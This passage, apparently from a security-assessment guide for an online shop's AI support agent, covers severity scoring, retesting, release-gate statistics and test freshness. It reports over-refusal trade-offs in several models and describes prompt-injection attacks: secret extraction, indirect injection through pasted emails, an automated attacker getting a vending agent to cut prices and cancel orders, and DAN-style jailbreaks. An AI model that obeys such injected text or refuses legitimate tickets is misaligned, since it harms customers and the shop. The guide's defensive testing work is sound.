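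Some of the errors may occur because the language models haven't learned how assessors usually fill the gaps. Marchiori, Donadel and Conti (2025), in *Can LLMs Classify CVEs?*, tested seven mostly small models on 1,000 recent flaws. The best accuracy was 98% for attack vector but only 48% for privileges and 47% for availability. A conventional classifier trained on past records reached 73% for privileges and 77% for availability. The test samples differed, so the comparison is rough, but the descriptions evidently contain useful information that the language models didn't use.

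Written rules can help models score vulnerabilities more accurately. In *Knowledge-Driven Large Language Models for Automating CVSS Score Prediction*, Mirtaheri, Majd and colleagues (2025) gave models explicit expert rules for each metric, and GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 59% to over 82%.

There is less evidence on newer models, and it is mixed. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), panels of simulated experts estimated risks in two rounds. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from one human panel's by about 5 percentage points, less than the difference between two human panels. But *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) found that five models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated risks on average 1.66 points lower than human experts.

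*Narratives Mislead* (2026) tested models on bug bounty reports, and the best accuracy was about 50%. It did not test the newest models systematically. In its worked examples, a frontier model with tools calculated every score correctly, but one report's narrative still misled it. Better models will probably make fewer such mistakes, but no model can reliably infer a permission that the report never mentions.

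The shop can avoid part of this problem because its own records list the agent's tools and permissions. If it uses a model to score findings, it should supply the full record and the scoring rules, ask only for the vector and reasons, and compute the score with a calculator, as *Narratives Mislead* recommends. It should also leave out the attack text, which might manipulate the scoring model too.

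### Why averages mislead

Severity bands form an ordinal scale: Critical is worse than High, but the scale does not define how much worse. Adding or averaging the bands requires assigning them numbers, and the choice of numbers can determine the result.

Suppose one application has a Critical finding and four Low ones, and another has five Medium findings. If a team numbers the bands from 1 for Low to 4 for Critical, the first application averages 1.6 and the second 2.0, so the first looks safer despite its Critical finding. If the team instead uses 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, the averages are about 201 and 10, and the first application looks far worse, even though the findings and the order of the bands are the same.

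Sums have the same problem. With the numbers 1 to 4, nine Low findings add up to more than two Critical ones.

FIRST built CVSS version 4.0 from experts' rankings, so a score of 8.0 doesn't mean twice the harm of a 4.0, although the decimal place makes the scores look more like measurements. Averaging them can hide a Critical finding, since one finding at 9.3 and four at 2.1 average 3.5, which is Low.

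A manager who wants a summary should get the number of findings in each band and the worst finding. Expected losses in dollars can be added together, since a dollar is worth the same in every estimate, but the total is only as reliable as the guesses used to calculate it.

Averaging several scorers' ratings can also hide a real dispute. If one person rates a finding Medium and another Critical, the average is High, which neither chose. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI answers about mental health and disagreed most on the highest-stakes items. They had different views of what an AI system should do, so an average could have represented a view that none of them held.

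### Scoring each finding twice

The shop has two people score every finding. They use the same record and the same version of the method, and neither sees the other's answers. For each metric, they write a sentence that gives their reason and cites the evidence, such as the tool log or a passage in FIRST's documentation. This discourages people from working backwards from the score they want. One participant in the survey by Wunder and colleagues admitted choosing a physical attack vector only to get a Low score.

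The team also keeps a small set of reference findings with agreed scores and reasons, including at least one in each band. New scorers rate these first without seeing the answers. Comparing their scores with the agreed ones can show whether someone is always stricter or more lenient than the others. In *FUSE* (2026), a study of dangerous AI capabilities, one expert scored consistently more strictly than two colleagues. Every few months, the team puts an old finding back in the queue without its score, to check whether its standards have changed.

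The team saves both sets of answers before the scorers talk. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) could not report how well its raters agreed because nobody had kept their individual scores. The shop has too few findings to calculate a useful alpha now, but it may have enough in a year or two.

The scorers then compare severity bands. If the second scorer treats unreliable success as an attack requirement, Finding A falls from 8.7 to 7.7 but stays High, while Finding B falls from 5.3 (Medium) to 2.3 (Low). The scorers have to discuss Finding B and should apply their decision to both findings.

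The scorers discuss the metrics on which they differ, not the final number. Some disagreements are about facts, such as whether one ticket can expose every order, and a further test can resolve them. When they disagree about interpretation, such as which AIVSS factors count for Finding B, the team writes a rule and uses it for every later finding.

If the scorers still disagree, they record a range. For example, if one of them thinks a self-service account is not a privilege, Finding A's entry becomes "8.7 to 9.3, High to Critical", with both vectors and the disputed metric. The repair deadline follows the higher band unless the manager responsible for the risk gives a signed reason for using the lower one.

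## Retesting after every change

Every score depends on tests of one baseline, so a score can stop applying after a change even if two assessors agree on it. When the shop changes its agent, the team has to work out which test results still hold.

### Which changes void a result

| Change | Why old results may no longer hold | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New or updated model | It may resist attacks better or worse, and use tools differently | All automated attacks and ordinary tickets |
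| Edited system prompt | The edit may remove or weaken a rule | The short suite, then the full run before release |
| New tool or permission | The same injection may do more damage | The tool's access checks, and new attacks aimed at the tool |
| New data source | More people may be able to put text in front of the model | Indirect injection through that source |
| Changed filter | It may miss attacks or block customers | Reworded attacks and ordinary tickets |

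Some changes require more than rerunning the old attacks. If the shop added a refund tool, the tickets for Finding A might still succeed in 6% of runs, but each success could now cost money. The team would need new attacks aimed at refunds and a new severity score. But a new model does not invalidate a test in which testers called the order tools directly, because the model took no part in it.

When an application gains a new data source, the OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to import a hostile document through the real process and confirm that the search retrieves it before checking whether the model follows its instructions. Otherwise, a clean result may only mean that the text never reached the model. Testers should also query the index directly with different users' credentials, because a search that returns a document the user isn't allowed to see has already failed, even if the model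 doesn't use it.

OWASP lists three triggers for a new AIVSS assessment: a material change to the architecture, a significant change in the threat landscape, and a scheduled risk review, such as a quarterly or annual one. Its examples of architectural changes are new agents, tools, models, memory stores, orchestration layers and outside integrations. Threat changes include new attack patterns and regulatory guidance. OWASP also asks assessors to consider how agents, tools, policies and workflows interact. The examples don't include prompt edits or filter changes, and people can disagree about what is "material", so the shop treats every row of the table as a trigger.

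Sometimes the owner doesn't know that the model has changed. A name like GPT-4o can refer to several dated snapshots. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), which examines common mistakes in security research on language models, notes that Microsoft has even updated a downloadable model without renaming it. The shop should request a dated snapshot if its provider offers one and log the model identifier returned with each reply. It should also run a short test in any week when it has made no changes itself, because the provider may have altered a filter or a default setting.

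### How updates have changed resistance

*Chasing Shadows* measured how much snapshots of the same model can differ. The researchers put a secret key in the system prompt, told the model to keep it confidential and tried to extract it. They made about 1,000 attempts on each snapshot, using 16 types of attack.

| Model | Attack success rate, oldest snapshot first |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.63%, 16.11% |
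| GPT-4 | 9.56%, 8.05% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.81%, 2.13%, 2.31% |
| GPT-4o | 1.01%, 0.10%, 0.20% |

The rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo more than tripled, which is far too large a change to be chance. The last change for GPT-4o was about one extra success in 1,000 attempts, too small to indicate a real difference. All of these models are old, so the figures don't predict how much a current model will change, but they show that a newer snapshot can be easier to attack.

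Owners who run their own models can change security test results without changing the model's name. Many of them use quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. Attacks on CodeLlama 7b at 4 bits succeeded 15% of the time on Ollama's version and 58% on TheBloke's. In these tests, heavy quantization tended to make models more vulnerable, although Ollama's Llama 2 resisted attacks better at 2 bits than without quantization.

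Recent releases mostly resist prompt injection better than earlier ones. The Hacker News' *OpenAI’s GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on a benchmark of direct injections. OpenAI had trained it against GPT-Red, a model that learns to write attacks. TechRepublic reports that in a later test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks. However, a model may do worse against an attacker it wasn't trained against. OpenAI describes the next model, GPT-6 Astra, as significantly more robust still.

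Other results have got worse. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT 5.5* notes that GPT-5.5 was slightly weaker against jailbreaks than GPT-5.4 Thinking. An update can also improve one result and worsen another. When Anthropic gave coding agents malicious requests, Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% and Opus 5 refused 83.6%. But when the agents operated a computer screen, Mythos 5.1 refused 85.7% and Opus 5 refused 93.8%. An owner who moved from Opus 5 to the newer model would gain or lose protection depending on what the agent does.

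Changing a single setting can matter as much as changing the model. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* reports that turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast lowered the success rate of multi-turn attacks from 88.3% to about 43.5%. The baseline record should therefore include settings that seem to affect only cost or speed.

### Three layers of testing

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* recommends treating every model update as a security event, especially if the application has tools or private data. Running every test after every edit would be too slow, so the shop uses three layers of testing. The costs below are invented and assume five cents per run and $1,000 per day for a human tester.

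| | Short regression suite | Full automated run | Human testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | After every change, and weekly | Before each release, and monthly | After a new model, tool or data source |
| Size | 100 attack runs, 50 ordinary tickets, direct calls to the tools | 4,000 attack runs, 500 ordinary tickets | Two testers for a week |
| Cost | $7.50 | $225, plus time to read the results | $10,000 |
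| Catches | Broken access checks and large jumps in success rates | Smaller changes, reworded attacks, failures late in a conversation | New attack paths and weaknesses in approval procedures |
| Misses | Small changes and unfamiliar attacks | Attacks outside its search methods | Rare failures, because people make few attempts |

The direct calls to the tools are the most valuable part of the short suite. An access check should refuse a stranger's order every time, so one call per function is enough and any failure is a real fault. The attack runs are less precise. If attacks usually succeed 2% of the time and the suite raises an alarm at six or more successes in 100 runs, it will give a false alarm about 1.5% of the time. It will almost always catch a rise to 20%, but a rise to 6% only about 56% of the time.

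A fixed suite also becomes less informative as models improve. *GPT-Red* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, meaning they score so well that the tests no longer distinguish one version from the next. The shop therefore has to update its attacks as well as rerun them.

The full run should include long conversations. Cisco tested 15 models, and their ranking changed between single-message and multi-turn attacks. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.7% of the time with single messages and 24.7% of the time over multiple turns, so a suite of single messages could miss most of the attacks that would work on that model.

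Automated attackers can also find flaws specific to one business. OpenAI used GPT-Red to attack a vending machine run by an AI agent from Andon Labs. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a $100 item for $0.50 and cancel another customer's order. The cancellation is similar to Finding A.

The value of human testers is less clear than it used to be. In the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, people broke cases that an automated search could not, but GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 with indirect injections in more scenarios than human testers did. People are still needed to test attacks that involve other people. For example, the OWASP AI Exchange recommends testing whether urgent wording or a long queue of requests leads employees to approve actions they would normally stop. The lifecycle survey adds that real attackers can wait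 for maintenance windows and combine small weaknesses in several components, which few automated test suites imitate.

### Testing ordinary use

An agent that refused every ticket would pass all the shop's attack tests, so the suite also includes ordinary requests. Some of these should look a little like attacks. For example, a customer who writes "ignore my last message, the new address is below" is only correcting a mistake, but a crude injection filter may block the ticket.

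Anthropic uses paired tests of this kind for its coding agents, with 61 malicious requests and 61 benign or dual-use ones, each run ten times. Mythos 5.1 refused more of the malicious requests than Opus 5 but completed slightly fewer of the benign and dual-use ones (98.4% versus 99.7%). Anthropic found a similar trade-off in Sonnet 5, which refused malicious cyber requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

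The team should also check whether the agent finishes a customer's task while under attack. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for indirect injection, GPT-4o-mini completed 77.5% of tasks normally and 62.6% when the data contained an attack. A broken test can also make a model look secure. In the same benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an attack success rate of only 3.2%, but a spending limit had cut its runs short. The shop should count timeouts and interrupted runs separately, because they give little evidence of whether the attack would have worked.

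Test results are comparable only if testers also use the same method to detect successful attacks. Averaged over all the models in *INFUSE*, a language-model judge counted 19.6% of runs as compromised, while a rule-based check counted 15.4%. A team that changed its detector and its model together could mistake that gap for a regression.

### A release gate with numbers

A release gate is a rule for deciding whether a new version can go live based on its test results. Suppose the shop runs 20 hostile tickets ten times each before and after a model update. The attacks succeed in 4 of 200 runs before the update and 12 of 200 after it, so the success rate triples from 2% to 6%. But the counts are small, and some of the difference may be luck.

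A two-proportion z-test compares the difference with the variation that chance would produce:

z = (r₂ − r₁) / √(r(1 − r)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs, and r is the combined rate, 16/400 or 4%. The result is z = 0.04/0.0196, or 2.04, which gives a p-value of about 0.04. If the update had made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about 4% of the time.

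Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation in the z-test. It takes the 16 successes as given and calculates how often chance alone would split them this unevenly between two groups of 200 runs. Its p-value is about 0.07, so with the usual threshold of 0.05, the shop would block the release under the z-test and allow it under Fisher's. If the team tested only for increases, which are what the gate is meant to catch, the p-values would be about 0.02 for the z-test and 0.035 for Fisher's, and the shop would block the release under either test. The team should choose the test and the direction before it sees the results, so that people who want to release can't pick whichever combination allows it.

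**Sample size.** With 200 runs of each version, the z-test would detect a true rise from 2% to 6% only about half the time. The team needs about 376 runs of each version to detect it 80% of the time, and about 3,800 to detect a rise from 2% to 3%. If a gate blocks only on a significant increase, a team can therefore pass almost every time by running only ten attacks.

A safer rule is to require evidence that the new version is not much worse. In this example, a 95% interval for the change runs from almost zero to about 8 percentage points. If the shop will tolerate a rise of at most three points, it cannot release the new version yet, because the data don't rule out a larger rise. If each version had failed to resist 8 of 400 attacks, the interval would extend about two points either side of zero, and the shop could release the new version.

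Cisco proposes a simpler rule, under which a company holds a model for review if attack success rates rise by more than three percentage points on the attack techniques and content types where they are highest. This rule ignores sample size. If an attack works half the time on both versions and the team runs it 200 times on each, chance alone will produce a rise of more than three points in about a quarter of comparisons. The rule is also too lenient for attacks that rarely succeed, since a rise from 0.1% to 3% would pass.

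If the shop compares 20 types of attack separately, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. When an attack raises an alarm, it is better to rerun that attack on both versions with fresh attempts, and to block the release only if the second run also raises an alarm. This lowers the chance of a false block to about 5%. The shop could instead divide the threshold by 20, to 0.0025, but the gate would then miss many real regressions.

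The total can also hide a serious change in one ticket. Suppose all eight extra successes came from a ticket that worked in none of its ten runs before the update and in eight of ten after it. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.0007 for that ticket, or 0.014 after multiplying by 20 to correct for the number of tickets. The regression is probably real, so the team should compare results ticket by ticket as well as overall.

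**Severity.** The seriousness of the outcome should decide how much proof the team demands.

| What the attack achieves | Rule | Decision for 4 and 12 successes |
|---|---|---|
| Opens, changes or deletes another customer's order | Any confirmed success blocks the release | Block, and restrict the old version too |
| Reveals a system prompt with no secrets in it | Release only if the data rule out a rise of more than three points | Hold and run more tests |
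| Makes the agent reply in rhyme | Block only if a rerun confirms the rise | Release after a rerun, unless it confirms the rise |

For the most serious outcomes, significance tests are irrelevant. Four successes in 200 were already too many, so the new version would be unacceptable even if it did no worse than the old one.

The team should also set an upper limit on the success rate for each lesser outcome. If it compared each version only with the previous one, ten releases could each add two points and pass the gate, raising the rate by 20 points in total.

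OWASP suggests that a committee classify each agent as high, moderate or low risk and require deeper review for the higher classes. The shop is too small for a committee, but someone other than the developer should sign any exception to the gate.

### Verifying a fix

After 14 days, the shop's developers report that the order tools now check who owns each order. The team replays the original attack on the same copy of the system, with only the fix added. If the fix did nothing, each attempt would still fail 94% of the time, so the team needs 49 failures in a row to make luck an unlikely explanation (0.94^49 is about 5%). Replaying the ticket that worked most often takes fewer attempts. If it used to work nine times out of ten, two failures in a row would happen only 1% of the time if the fix did nothing.

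Developers sometimes block the example in the report without fixing the flaw, so the testers next try variants of the attack. They reword the instructions, hide them in an attachment or a delivery note, and spread them over several messages. They also target every function that touches orders, because a developer may have added the check to the function that opens an order but forgotten the one that searches for orders by postcode.

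The testers then call the tools without the model. Signed in as one customer, they try to retrieve, change and delete another customer's order. Every call should fail, and the same calls should work on the customer's own orders. They also look at where the tool gets the customer's identity. If the model supplies the customer number in the tool call, hidden instructions can make it supply someone else's, and the request will pass the check. The number has to come from the signed-in session that created the ticket.

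Finally, the team rescores the finding. With a working ownership check, one customer can no longer reach another's orders through a ticket, so Finding A's impacts are all None and its CVSS score is 0. The team closes the finding, keeps the tickets in the regression suite and reconnects any tools it had switched off.

If a customer pastes a seller's email into a ticket and the email contains hidden instructions, the agent acts with that customer's rights, so the ownership check will still let it delete the customer's own orders. This is a separate finding with a different victim, and it may need a confirmation step before deletions.

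### Lowering a rate and closing a path

The shop could have tried to fix Finding A in the model instead, with a stronger warning in the prompt, a model trained to resist injection or a detector in front of the model. Suppose this cut the attack's success rate from 6% to 0.06%. An attacker who filed 100 tickets would then have about a 6% chance of at least one success, down from nearly 100%. With 1,000 tickets, the chance would be 45%. The CVSS score would still be 8.7 because a successful attack would do as much damage as before. The next model update could also undo the improvement.

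An ownership check compares two customer numbers without interpreting the ticket, so the ticket's wording can't change the result. A code change could still break the check, so the direct calls belong in the short suite.

An experiment with more than 20,000 attacks supports this distinction. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker tried to extract secrets from nine defence configurations, learning from each response over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was a filter in the application's own code, which checked each reply before the user saw it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

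Such a filter needs to recognise the text it protects. It could search for an exact password, but it would be less reliable for Finding B, since the agent might translate or paraphrase its prompt. For Finding A, a filter on replies would not stop a deletion.

### Vassilev's argument that guardrails cannot be complete

There is also a theoretical argument for continual retesting. Vassilev (2026), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, argues that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. NIST, where Vassilev is a senior scientist, promoted the result as a reason to give up "one and done" security.

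The argument adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent set of rules that can express arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev starts with a policy that divides prompts into acceptable and unacceptable. There are infinitely many unacceptable prompts, because anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless text. A checker is a program that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof the program can verify.

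The next step uses statements of the form "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n". There are only finitely many programs of length n or less, so the statement must be true for some unacceptable prompts. A program could search through all prompts and proofs until the checker accepts a proof of such a statement, and then output that x. This program contains only the number n and some fixed instructions, so for large n it is shorter than n. Its output of x would then contradict the statement it had proved. The search can therefore never succeed, and some true statements have no proof that the checker will accept.

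This first version assumes prompts of any length and unlimited computing power. A second theorem covers real models, whose inputs are finite. It assumes that the policy has far fewer rules than there are possible prompts and that programs can be as long as necessary.

The main weakness is the step from the theorem to security. The unprovable statement is about the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt, not about whether the prompt is harmful. A filter can block a prompt without using any information about such programs. Vassilev also draws x from the set of prompts that the policy already blocks, so the proof doesn't produce a harmful prompt that gets through. A filter that rejects every prompt would be useless as a product, but it is a counterexample to the broad claim. In the finite case, a complete list of bad prompts could exist in principle, even if nobody could compile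 it.

The conclusion is still plausible for filters that have to interpret language, and other work supports it better. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) considers a guardrail that decides whether an agent may run a program. It proves that if a program's behaviour is what makes it dangerous, no algorithm can block every dangerous program and allow every harmless one. A guardrail can still block every dangerous program if it also blocks some harmless ones. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) reaches a similar result for defences wrapped around a model, but only if the defence responds continuously to changes in the input and preserves the model's usefulness.

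These results don't rule out an effective ownership check. The check refuses every request for another customer's order, including harmless ones, so it doesn't have to work out what the customer intended. A prompt can only make the agent request an order, and the tool can still refuse. Vassilev counts access controls among the guardrails, and overstates the risk in NIST's announcement by saying that some prompt can potentially defeat "any defensive infrastructure".

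Vassilev's practical advice doesn't depend on the proof. Owners should keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails when they find one, and limit the damage from the attacks they miss. The aim is to make a new attack require more resources than attackers have. The proof doesn't include a method for finding new attacks, so each update can still increase the resources attackers need. For the shop, limiting the damage should come first, because the ownership check also works against tickets that no tester has thought of.

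## Checking that the assessment's content is still current

An assessment can become outdated even if nobody changes the application. Researchers publish new attacks, OWASP renumbers its list of risks, the shop withdraws a help page that is still in its search index, and attackers start using a flaw they had ignored. A freshness check is a dated check that the material behind an assessment is still current. The term has no standard definition in AI security, so a team has to write down what it checks, how often, and what happens when a check is late.

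### How attack tools change

Many teams take their attacks from open tools. One of the best known is garak, a free scanner from NVIDIA with more than 190 probes, each testing for one kind of weakness. Rubinlake's *Garak Assess* lists new versions in May, August and September 2026. Garak's developers also sort probes into tiers by importance, and the lowest tier holds those that are duplicated, deprecated, erratic or not adversarial. A default run includes only the probes marked as active. A record of "garak, default settings" may therefore refer to different tests in May and September, so it should give the version and list the probes.

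Microsoft's PyRIT, a toolkit for building such tests, has changed more abruptly. According to Rubinlake's *PyRIT Assess*, version 1.0 renamed core concepts and dropped support for older scripts. It also added techniques from garak, so a team that runs both tools may get less variety than it expects. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of pyrit* shows that earlier releases also renamed components, while adding new ways to disguise text and score replies. A scheduled job that hides the error after such a change and records no successful attacks is more dangerous than a script that visibly crashes, so the team should check how many attacks each run sent.

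Promptfoo has a language model write many of its attacks from a description of the application. This keeps the attacks varied, but two runs are comparable only if the second reuses the attacks saved from the first. If the description is a year old, the attacks will miss any tool the shop has added since.

### When a better pass rate means an older test

Published attacks tend to become less effective because developers train models and build filters to resist them. New attacks may still work, as Anthropic found when it tested Claude Opus 5 with the newer version of Shade.

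Suppose the shop collected 100 attacks in January and another 50 that researchers published later in the year. It runs both sets against its agent with the old model and with the new one.

| Attacks resisted | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 attacks from January | 80 (80%) | 95 (95%) |
| 50 newer attacks | 24 (48%) | 25 (50%) |

The new model is much better than the old one against attacks its developer could have known about, but hardly better against the rest. A team that kept only the January set would therefore report a large improvement. Combining the sets would misleadingly show no improvement, because the new model resists 120 of the 150 attacks, or 80%, the same rate the old model had in January.

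The shop therefore keeps a fixed set of attacks to compare versions and a current set that it replaces regularly, and reports their results separately. It also runs the attacks against a copy of the agent without its filters and warnings. If an attack fails even there, its failure against the real agent is not evidence that the filters work, so the team can archive it. Attacks from the shop's own past findings stay in the regression suite, because a later change could bring the flaw back.

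Some scores have the opposite problem and can fall while the application stays the same. As garak's *Calibration* explains, the tool compares a target's pass rate with those of a "bag" of recent models:

z = (p − m)/s

p is the target's pass rate, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the pass rates in the bag. Suppose the shop's agent resists 80% of a probe's attacks. If the models in the bag average 70% with a standard deviation of 10 points, the agent's z-score is +1, well above average. If the developers then put in newer models that average 88% with a standard deviation of 8 points, the same agent's z-score is −1.

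garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* describes how the tool turns such results into a single number from 1 to 5, where 5 is best. It grades each test on both the pass rate and the z-score and keeps the lower grade. It then takes a harmonic mean, which gives extra weight to poor results, within each of the top two tiers, and counts the first tier twice as heavily as the second. The developers warn that no garak score is stable over time, and that a newer version will most likely give the same target a worse one. They intend this, and advise comparing scores only between runs with the same version and configuration. The tool prints a checksum, a short code computed from the run's details, and two runs with different checksums are not comparable.

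Replacing a single probe also breaks a trend, because garak has no common scale for comparing scores from different probes. When the shop upgrades the tool, it should run the old and new versions on the same day against the same agent. Any difference between the two results then comes from the tool or from random variation.

### Detectors that stop recognising success

A test can use the latest attacks and still miss successful ones because its detector is out of date. One of garak's detectors looks for the label "DAN", which a well-known jailbreak makes the model print at the start of its reply. If a newer version of the jailbreak leaves out the label, the detector counts a successful attack as a failed one.

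garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* sets out how the developers measure such errors on replies that people or language models have already labelled. Precision is the share of the detector's alarms that are right, and recall is the share of real successes it finds. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A detector with a precision of 80% and a recall of 90% has an F1 score of 0.85, which garak classes as excellent. If attackers drop the label in half of the successful attacks the detector used to find, recall falls to 45%. With the same number of false alarms, precision falls to 67% and F1 to 0.54, which is moderate. An attack with a true success rate of 6% would then be measured as 2.7%, not counting false alarms. The developers have evaluated only some of the detectors, and each evaluation is dated (19 January 2026 in the documentation's example).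 A good F1 score is weak evidence of how well a detector finds attacks that appeared months after its evaluation.

The shop's own detectors can also become outdated. The script for Finding B searches replies for sentences from the system prompt. If a developer rewrites the prompt and nobody updates the script, it will search for sentences that no longer exist and report no leaks. Before each run, the testers therefore give every detector a few replies and tool logs that contain known successes, including a reply that quotes the current prompt. If a detector misses one, they repair it before they test the agent.

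A detector hosted by another company can disappear. Google's Perspective API, which scores text for toxicity, will stop working after 31 December 2026. Google is offering no direct help with migration, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. The closure affects many old results, because *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) documents that the service has been the de facto standard for measuring toxicity automatically in language model research. Some teams may depend on it unknowingly through a tool they use. For example, release notes for an early version of garak, reproduced by Safety CLI, mention a change to how the tool handled the service's request limits.

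Suppose the shop uses Perspective to flag abusive replies. It should choose a replacement and run both services on the same saved replies before the end of December. A threshold of 0.8 on one service may correspond to 0.6 on the other, and from January the shop will no longer be able to compare them. It should also test what its script does when the connection is blocked. If the script treats a missing score as zero, every reply will look harmless from 1 January.

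### Category numbers that change meaning

Security reports often label findings with a number from OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications. The 2026 edition kept all ten categories from 2025 but reordered eight of them and renamed one, as Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* summarises. Excessive Agency rose from sixth to third, Improper Output Handling fell from fifth to tenth, and System Prompt Leakage became Hidden Context Exposure. According to a mapping by Respan, a company that sells tests for AI agents, six of the numbers have had a different meaning in every edition.

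| Number | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM03 | Training Data Poisoning | Supply Chain | Excessive Agency |
| LLM05 | Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Improper Output Handling | Data and Model Poisoning |
| LLM06 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Excessive Agency | Unbounded Consumption |
| LLM07 | Insecure Plugin Design | System Prompt Leakage | Misinformation |
| LLM08 | Excessive Agency | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Hidden Context Exposure |
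| LLM10 | Model Theft | Unbounded Consumption | Improper Output Handling |

Suppose the shop's report from spring 2026 files Finding A under LLM06 and Finding B under LLM07, which were both correct at the time. In the current list, LLM06 is Unbounded Consumption, which is about runaway computing costs, and LLM07 is Misinformation. A developer who looks up Finding A there might add a spending cap, which does nothing to stop one customer from opening another's order. The report should give the year and name, as in "LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency", and can add "LLM03:2026" after it.

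Translating a category's number is not always enough, because its content can change too. For example, a clean result for System Prompt Leakage does not cover the tool descriptions and retrieved documents that Hidden Context Exposure includes. Prompt Injection has been LLM01 in all three editions, but the 2026 entry adds instructions hidden in images and audio. If the shop's customers can attach photographs to tickets and the testers used only text, the old "LLM01: tested" does not cover instructions hidden in those photographs, even though the number is unchanged.

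The year in the title is a poor guide to when the team should look for a new edition. OWASP dated the 2025 list 18 November 2024, and OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) came out on 3 August 2026. A team that checked once a year in January would keep using the old numbers for five months after that release.

A recent source can also be wrong. Cyber Security News, in an article about the 2026 edition, lists Misinformation as LLM08, Hidden Context Exposure as LLM09 and Unbounded Consumption as LLM10. SC Media and Respan both place them seventh, eighth and sixth. The shop should copy the numbers from OWASP's own document, not from news reports.

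Mappings between frameworks also go out of date. Invicti explains that OWASP has replaced the links in each entry with a single appendix that maps the ten risks to named versions of nine other frameworks, including AIVSS and the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). Naming the versions keeps a mapping's meaning fixed when a framework changes. But the appendix dates from August, so it cannot reflect CWE 5.0, which came out in October. OWASP has also released a separate crosswalk between its guidance and other frameworks, and a team that uses it alongside the appendix should note the date of each.

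### What has changed in CWE-1427

CWE-1427, the catalogue's entry for prompt injection, first appeared in version 4.16 in November 2024. Its change history lists four later revisions.

| Version | Date | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 4.18 | 9 September 2025 | References |
| 4.19 | 11 December 2025 | Examples of real flaws, and whether the weakness can result from others |
| 4.20 | 30 April 2026 | Relationships to other entries |
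| 5.0 | 28 October 2026 | Worked examples |

None of these changed the definition or the advice on when to use the entry. A finding that the shop correctly filed under CWE-1427 in 2025 therefore still belongs there, even though the entry has changed four times.

The worked examples matter more to developers, who may copy them. In version 4.19.1, one example is an agent with a secret token in its system prompt. The suggested improvement is to tell the model to refuse any request for the token, and the entry then describes the risk as "significantly mitigated". It adds that the developer could go further and remove the secret. The first suggestion is now poor advice, because defences that relied on the model to keep a secret failed in later tests. A team that copied the example before October should compare it with the current entry.

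Version 5.0 also changed the format of the whole catalogue. CWE's *News & Events* (2026) lists major changes to 1,179 entries, three deprecated weaknesses and a new name, "groupings", for categories. Software that reads the catalogue may look for a field that no longer exists. To give users time to adapt, CWE released version 4.21 on the same day with parallel content in the old format, although some of the new information appears there only as notes. A team on 4.21 is therefore up to date, and a check that only compared version numbers would wrongly flag it as outdated.

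### Deleted and corrected documents

An application can also give outdated answers because it stores copies of its documents or past answers. Suppose the shop lets its agent search the help pages. The search index holds pieces of each page and their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of the text. The shop may also use a semantic cache, which stores past answers and reuses one when a new question is similar enough to an earlier one. Deleting a page from the website doesn't remove its pieces from the index or the answers based on it from the cache.

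Attack tests are unlikely to reveal the problem. Respan notes that many weaknesses in this layer do not require the retrieved text to contain any instructions. The shop needs a separate test, which it can run with a harmless page:

1. Publish a page about an invented product with a unique name, and confirm that the index returns it.
2. Ask the agent about the product in two different ways, so that the cache stores the answers.
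3. Delete the page, then query the index directly and repeat both questions at once, after an hour and after a day.
4. Record how long the last copy survived.

The team should repeat the test after it restores a backup, which can bring deleted pages back.

To test a corrected page, the testers change a fact on it, such as shortening the return period from 30 days to 14. The index may then hold both versions, and the agent will quote whichever ranks higher for the customer's wording. So the testers ask about the changed fact in several ways and search the answers for the old figure.

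Testers should check restricted pages with two accounts. They mark a page as staff-only, ask about it as an employee, and then ask the same question as a customer. If the cache compares only the questions, it may return the employee's answer to the customer without checking the page's permissions. The cache should reuse an answer only for people with the same access rights.

The deletion test is also useful after an attack, because the shop has to know that removing a hostile page removes all the copies.

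### Forged dates and changed tools

Search systems often rank recent documents or those from official sources higher. This helps only if an attacker can't fake the date or the source. A supplier who can upload product sheets might falsely state on one that the legal department approved it this week. If the system reads dates and authors from the text, that sheet may outrank the shop's genuine policy.

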